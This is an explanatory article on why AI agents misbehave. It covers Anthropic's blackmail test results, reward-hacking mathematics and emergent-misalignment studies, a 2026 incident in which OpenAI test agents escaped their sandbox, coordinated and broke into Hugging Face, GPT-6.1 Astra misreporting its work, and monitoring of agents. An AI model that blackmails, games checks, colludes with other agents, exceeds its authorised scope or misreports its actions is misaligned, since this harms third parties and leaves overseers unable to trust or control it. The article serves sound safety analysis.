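Anthropic found the same problem in its own models. In one of its tests, a model acts as an agent in an invented scenario where it could blackmail someone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of cases, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of how it dealt with the problem.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that the behaviour largely came from pretraining and that fine-tuning had failed to discourage it. The other main explanation Anthropic considered was that fine-tuning had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary RLHF data from chats without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. In the longer, technical version of the post, Anthropic describes the model as falling back on what it had learned in pretraining.

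If that is correct, the model falls back on the base model's behaviour in situations the feedback did not cover. In stories, a threatened machine that finds a compromising email tends to use it for blackmail, and a model that has learned nothing else about such situations may do the same.

Anthropic trained a model on examples of advising users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. This improved the model's own conduct as an agent, even though the user faced the ethical choice in these examples. Anthropic suspects that the examples worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as the right answers. Training on documents about the company's constitution and fictional stories about a well-behaved AI also reduced misconduct by more than a factor of three, although these texts were unrelated to the test scenario. So training on text can affect a model's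 actions, provided the text covers more than whether a reply is polite and useful.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning none resorted to blackmail. This is a large improvement on one kind of misconduct, as measured by the developer, but it does not rule out other kinds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, too, has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers they are supposed to stay in) to cheat on tasks.

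### What later training can undo

Developers often train a model further after preference training, and the later training may reward something else. They now use a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose an agent faces a programming task that is impossible to solve honestly. After preference training, it stops and reports the problem 99.9% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time. The automatic check gives 1 point to a successful cheat and nothing to an honest report.

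The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/β). From a starting rate of 0.1%, cheating rises to 13% with β at 0.2 and to 96% with β at 0.1. The earlier preference for honesty still makes cheating less common than it would otherwise be, but the later training outweighs it. The low starting rate also does little to prevent the cheating from being discovered in training, because a run with a hundred thousand attempts would include about a hundred cheats to reward.

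Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, examined two copies of an o3-mini model trained on programming tasks, one of which had learned to cheat on unit tests. Neither copy showed any misalignment on the main evaluation, but the one that cheated became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while the other became less so.

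The researchers also trained versions of GPT-4o to exploit flaws in their rewards. These versions scored 0% on the main test too, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active in them than in ordinary GPT-4o. The spread was therefore limited, and a developer who used only the main test would have missed it.

Earlier safety training does not reliably prevent such effects. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that it can increase or reduce harmful misalignment during later reinforcement learning, depending on how developers design the training environment. It is therefore risky to assume that test results from just after preference training will still apply to the finished product.

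### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways round both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

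Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking requests switched off for the test. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

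ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving anything. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the right method. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. Learning about it seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. OpenAI's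 account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

METR had little choice but to use GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the transcripts, and says this analysis was often unreliable. METR did not check the classification of motives in detail, so the percentages are rough.

The agents' reasoning shows that many understood they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and others kept to some limits while ignoring larger ones. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though the group was using a hacked computer at the time. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none of those agents did.

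### Rational by which score?

A base model that continues a request with more requests does well on log loss, and the agents' conduct has a similar logic. They gained from a passing score, seemed to gain nothing from honestly reporting that the task was broken, and lost no points by searching for another day. A human tester with the same assignment would probably have reported the fault on the first afternoon, and no sensible person would have wanted anyone to break into another company to resolve it.

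The agents also misunderstood how they were scored. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check which method an agent had used, so they could have passed with the answers they already had. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents continued for days without improving their results. Their actions were rational only under a scoring rule they had imagined, since the real scorer did not reward the attack. They seem to have brought to the test a habit of looking for whatever would score well.

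### Feedback, rewards or containment?

OpenAI traces part of that habit to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected the code that evaluated them and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package. It used a flaw in the testing interface to obtain the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

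These are failures of automatic checks, and they are probably the best explanation of why the agents focused so much on scorers. But the evidence is that cheating rose during training and similar cheating then appeared in the test. It would be stronger if OpenAI had trained a copy of the model without those rewards and given it the same tasks. METR could not settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers.

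Some of the behaviour came from rewards for cheating, but OpenAI also trains some agents to work together, and believes that their unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. Developers normally want cooperation, but these agents carried it over to situations where they were supposed to work alone, much as InstructGPT carried instruction-following over to offensive requests.

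It is harder to say how far human feedback failed. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from METR's report, so outsiders cannot tell how many human judgements it had learned from or whether any of them were about actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is more informative, because OpenAI had prepared that model for the public. Its training did not reliably keep it within its instructions once the filters were off and other agents were urging it on. The agents also often remarked that they were out of bounds, which suggests that they had learned what people would object to, but they had not learned to stop.

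Containment also failed. The sandbox gave agents access to a service with unknown security flaws, and the monitors that OpenAI used on many training runs were not running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May.

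Better containment could have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed why the agents attempted it. OpenAI's later experiments make this distinction slightly less clear. Giving the agents the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, but the result suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on its surroundings.

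The published reports therefore support a combined explanation, in which automatic rewards probably encouraged the search for loopholes, other training did too little to stop it, and weak containment let it reach another company. The reports do not show how much each factor contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen alignment training. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that changes to the pretraining data and to grading during reinforcement learning made the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

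Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest otherwise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these attacks followed an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of scope. The model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

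The two findings may both be true. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Completing an attack also depends on skill. If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 73%, the results would roughly match those reported. Even then, a more capable model with the same inclinations does more harm, so alignment has to improve to keep the risk constant.

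On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it reported its work to users. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

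The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The press accounts include no failure rates, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause, so it would be premature to blame a particular kind of training. The accounts do show that the problem persisted despite the changes OpenAI made after July, and that this time OpenAI's tests detected it before release.

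### Judging how an agent worked

Annotators cannot read everything an agent does. Many of the transcripts METR examined ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Developers therefore have people decide what good conduct is and use models to check transcripts for it.

OpenAI is extending its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The earlier example of an impossible programming task illustrates what this could achieve. The table shows how often the agent would cheat after training, from a starting rate of 0.1%.

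| What earns a reward | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the check: 1 point | 13% | 96% |
| The same, plus half a point for stopping safely | 1.2% | 13% |
| The same, but the grader catches 90% of cheats and gives them nothing | 0.01% | 0.002% |

Rewarding a safe stop helps, but cheating still becomes more common if the share of cheats that go undetected is greater than the reward for stopping. If stopping earns half a point, the grader has to catch at least half of the cheats to prevent this increase.

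The reward for stopping would also teach an agent to give up on difficult tasks that it could sometimes solve. An agent that would solve a task 40% of the time earns an average of 0.4 points by trying and 0.5 by stopping. OpenAI had been trying to reduce this kind of laziness. A grader could avoid the problem by rewarding stopping only when a task is impossible, but for many of ExploitGym's tasks, nobody knew whether a solution existed.

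OpenAI is building training environments in which agents must ignore unauthorised instructions from other agents and keep to their original permissions even when they find exposed passwords. Anthropic found that training on a broad range of safety-relevant environments improved behaviour in new ones, and it warns developers not to assume that standard RLHF data will continue to generalise. Both approaches seem sensible, but the results of OpenAI's environments are not yet clear, and the experience with GPT-6.1 Astra gives some reason for caution.

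Monitoring can catch misbehaviour that training fails to prevent. One model reads another model's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and alerts people to anything suspicious. OpenAI now requires this for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is promising, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the incident is a fairly easy test.

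The method also depends on agents writing down what they intend. METR noticed that the agents tried hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

The monitors faced a new test on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. This was much faster than in July, when the agents had been active for more than a week before a security alert led OpenAI to them. It was still slow by the standard OpenAI had set in August for its most severe alerts, which gives staff 30 minutes to either establish that an alarm is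 false or pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically. People would then have to decide in advance which actions justify a shutdown, and would review each case only after the agent had stopped.
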